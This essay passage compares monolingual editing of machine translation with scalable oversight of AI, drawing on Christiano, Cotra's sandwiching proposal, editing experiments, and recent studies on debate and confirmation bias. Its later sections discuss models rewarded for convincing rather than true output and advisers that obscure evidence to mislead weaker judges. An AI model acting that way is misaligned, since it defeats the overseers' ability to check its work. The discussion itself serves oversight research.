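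Christiano was worried about a model that recommends, say, a business plan based on an intuition that nobody can check. People who ignore such advice may lose out to competitors who follow it, but those who follow it can judge the model only by results they can measure, which may not be the ones they care about. Hiring better-qualified supervisors helps only while some human has the relevant knowledge. Christiano was not worried about bad translations themselves, and he changed "safety problem" in the title after a reader said that it suggested he was.

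His own proposal, which he called a "vague hope", was to train a helper model that explains Klingon to an English speaker, who then tries to predict the next word of a Klingon text. Good explanations should lead to good predictions. One reader pointed out that a false explanation could also lead to the right prediction. If the text is a list of fruit and the next word is "pineapple", the helper's explanation could be that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza.

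### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

The Klingon problem is hard to study by experiment because nobody can check the answers. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a version in which the answers can be checked. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She thought it had learned enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate those strangers.

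Her design, which she called "sandwiching", uses a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group trains the model, with whatever help researchers can devise, and tries to match what the more capable group would have achieved. Translation is one of her three examples, along with programming and answering long questions in fields such as economics. Researchers would first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both. They would then try to match that model's performance using people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it. Researchers might help these people by training models to explain their choices in simpler terms, or by dividing the work among many people.

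In the discussion under the post, she endorsed a strict condition that neither the experts nor any data from them could play any part in the training. Otherwise a good result might only show that expert help works.

Experiments on monolingual editing had used a similar design years earlier, although they didn't train a model on the editors' work. In the study of The Chinese Room, people who knew no Chinese edited the translations with the help of tools, a bilingual translator set the standard, and bilingual judges graded the results.

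A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that an easier way to find non-experts is to take people who could do the task and limit their time or withhold some of the facts. Nitzke did this by hiding the English text from translators, but some of them worked out the English behind an odd German phrase, which someone who knew no English could not have done.

Another commenter thought the most likely failure was work that looks good to the supervisors but isn't. He compared the problem to drawing up a contract when only the business owner knows what the business needs and only the lawyer knows the law. He argued that people have faced this situation for centuries and still have no reliable way for the pair to do as well as an owner who is also an expert in contracts. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but expected that attempts at sandwiching would help to solve it. In translation, researchers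 can at least measure the failure, because a bilingual can count the wrong sentences that satisfied the supervisors.

Later work mostly used other tasks. When Cotra invited funding proposals later in 2021, her examples were legal and medical advice, programming and physics. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes a similar design and a first trial of it on question answering. "Scalable oversight" is the usual name for methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Nobody seems to have published a run of the French experiment as Cotra described it.

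### Recent experiments with translation

Han and colleagues' 2026 speech translation game has much the same structure. People with limited French decided which sentences to accept, and their decisions were judged against a professional translation. The game tested only the supervisors, since their decisions did not train the system. Cotra's condition would allow the French transcript as an aid, because the speech system produced it without expert help, but not the highlighted errors, which came from a program that had seen the correct English. Han and colleagues leave open how to support people who know none of the source language.

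Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied the reverse situation, in which people can read the source but not the translation. English speakers who knew no Spanish decided whether a Spanish translation of an English text was good enough to share, first without help and then with one of four aids: highlighted errors, a language model's explanation of the errors, a translation back into English, or a table of questions with answers drawn from the original and from the translation. All the aids except highlighting improved their decisions. The back-translation and the table, which let people compare meanings in English, helped more than the two aids that pointed out errors. The study did not test recipients of the Spanish text, who are in the monolingual editor's position.

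*Oversight of automated research via summarisation* replaces the human supervisor with a weaker language model. A strong model works out the grammar of an invented language from examples and writes a short summary of it. The weaker model then uses the summary either to translate new phrases or to judge whether a translation is correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated with 93% accuracy, but its summaries were far less useful to the weaker model than one would expect from that figure. Christiano had made the same point about the Spanish speaker, who could translate but could not necessarily hand over the evidence.

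### The source text, reading it and translating it

A person who checks a translation may lack the source text, the ability to read it or the ability to translate. Editing experiments have partly separated these three limitations. Nitzke's participants could translate, but they left far more errors of meaning without the source text than with it. Koehn's students could not read the source on their screens, and most did much worse than the professionals. The ACCEPT project did not recruit its forum volunteers as translators, but those who used the source scored higher on average than those who worked without it.

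On the simplest reading, these results suggest that checking meaning depends more on usable evidence about the source than on translation skill. Nitzke's translators had the skill but lacked the evidence, while Koehn's students were given evidence in a form they could not use. However, the three studies used different languages, systems and measures, and ACCEPT did not report how well its volunteers could translate.

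One recent result seems to contradict Nitzke's. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho had four professional translators mark errors in Brazilian Portuguese translations of English travel reviews and eBay help pages. They worked first without the English and, a week later, with it. On 41 sentences from Microsoft's system, they marked an average of 24 errors without the English and 29 with it, and their average quality ratings were almost the same (3.7 and 3.8 out of 5). The researchers classed 325 of all 333 reported errors (98%) as detectable from the Portuguese alone.

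The 98% figure is much higher than one would expect from Nitzke's results, but it does not mean each translator found 98% of the errors. One translator marked 6 errors in the 41 sentences without the source and 17 with it. On another set of texts, a second translator marked 29 errors in Microsoft's output without the source and 13 with it, so some of the 29 may have been false alarms. It is also easier to call an error detectable after someone has pointed it out.

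A careful reader could question many of the errors. In one, a "guest" who buys on eBay without an account became a hotel guest. The researchers classed only a few as undetectable, including a steep mountain ridge that became an "incredible" one. Another was the omission of a sentence telling customers that they need an account to bid in an auction, which would matter more to a customer than the hotel guest error.

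The translators preferred DeepL's output to Microsoft's both with and without the source. The study is good evidence that people can compare systems without the source, at least when they are professional translators who can see the whole document. It is weaker evidence on whether they could correct the errors they found, a step where many of Nitzke's participants made mistakes.

A more basic objection is that reading the source is itself a large part of translating. Anyone who reads French and writes good English can produce a rough English translation, and a professional mainly adds speed, precision and style. The ACCEPT volunteers may have done better with the source because they could translate a doubtful phrase in their heads. If so, the results show only the unsurprising fact that a checker needs one part of a translator's skill, the ability to understand the source.

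This objection is probably right for people working directly from a source text. Even the Japanese students who corrected the passage about Steve Jobs with the English beside it guessed when they did not know a sense of "credited". A direct test would have to measure reading and translating separately in the same people, and then see which better predicts how many errors they catch.

The objection is weaker when someone else puts the evidence into a form the checker can use. The users of The Chinese Room could not read Chinese, and the English speakers in the study by Ki and colleagues could not read Spanish, but both groups did better with suitable help. A dictionary or a program supplied the knowledge of the other language, so the checkers did not need it themselves, but they had to trust its source. In AI supervision, that source is often another AI system, which may miss the same errors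 as the first.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bilingual can usually settle whether a translation is right. The editing experiments depended on this, since their judges either knew both languages or used a translation by someone who did. Christiano's problem arises when no such person exists, and whale communication may soon provide a real example. Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate, prompted Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues to write *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. If a program turned whale sounds into plausible English, no bilingual could say whether it was correct.

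Cotra sees no particular reason for supervision methods to stop working when a model becomes slightly better than the best humans, if the same methods have already worked in several fields and for people at different levels of ability, without using expert knowledge. The history of monolingual editing gives some reason for doubt. Looking for broken grammar was a fairly good way for both novices and professionals to find errors in statistical translations, but it became less useful as the systems improved. To discover this weakness, researchers would have had to test the method on better systems as well as on different people.

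Statistical systems were also not trained to win readers' approval, although they favoured word sequences common in the target language, which could make an error look natural. A model trained on the ratings of people who can't check what its output means is rewarded for whatever they find convincing, whether or not it is true.

A system that argues for its answer can be harder to supervise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a single adviser tries to persuade a less informed judge and has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two who argued for opposite answers. In the experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A statistical translation system might drop a word by accident, but not to hide an error, so the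 editing studies may understate how often a system that tried to mislead editors would succeed.

In other ways, AI supervisors are better off than monolingual editors. They can ask the system questions or have a second model criticise its answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such criticism has helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. The paper distinguishes its own task, verifying or refuting a visible answer, from recovering hidden source material. A person reviewing a program has the whole program and may lack only the time or skill to follow it. Monolingual editing more closely resembles cases in which the supervisor has no access to the grounds for an answer, as with Christiano's business plan.

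Letting supervisors look for evidence themselves may not help them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The two simple supervision methods in the study showed no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether a method beats simply accepting the system's answers, and whether it still works on harder problems and with more capable models. In post-editing, accepting the system's answer means leaving the machine translation unedited, and two of the four ACCEPT volunteers who edited English without the source would have scored slightly higher that way.
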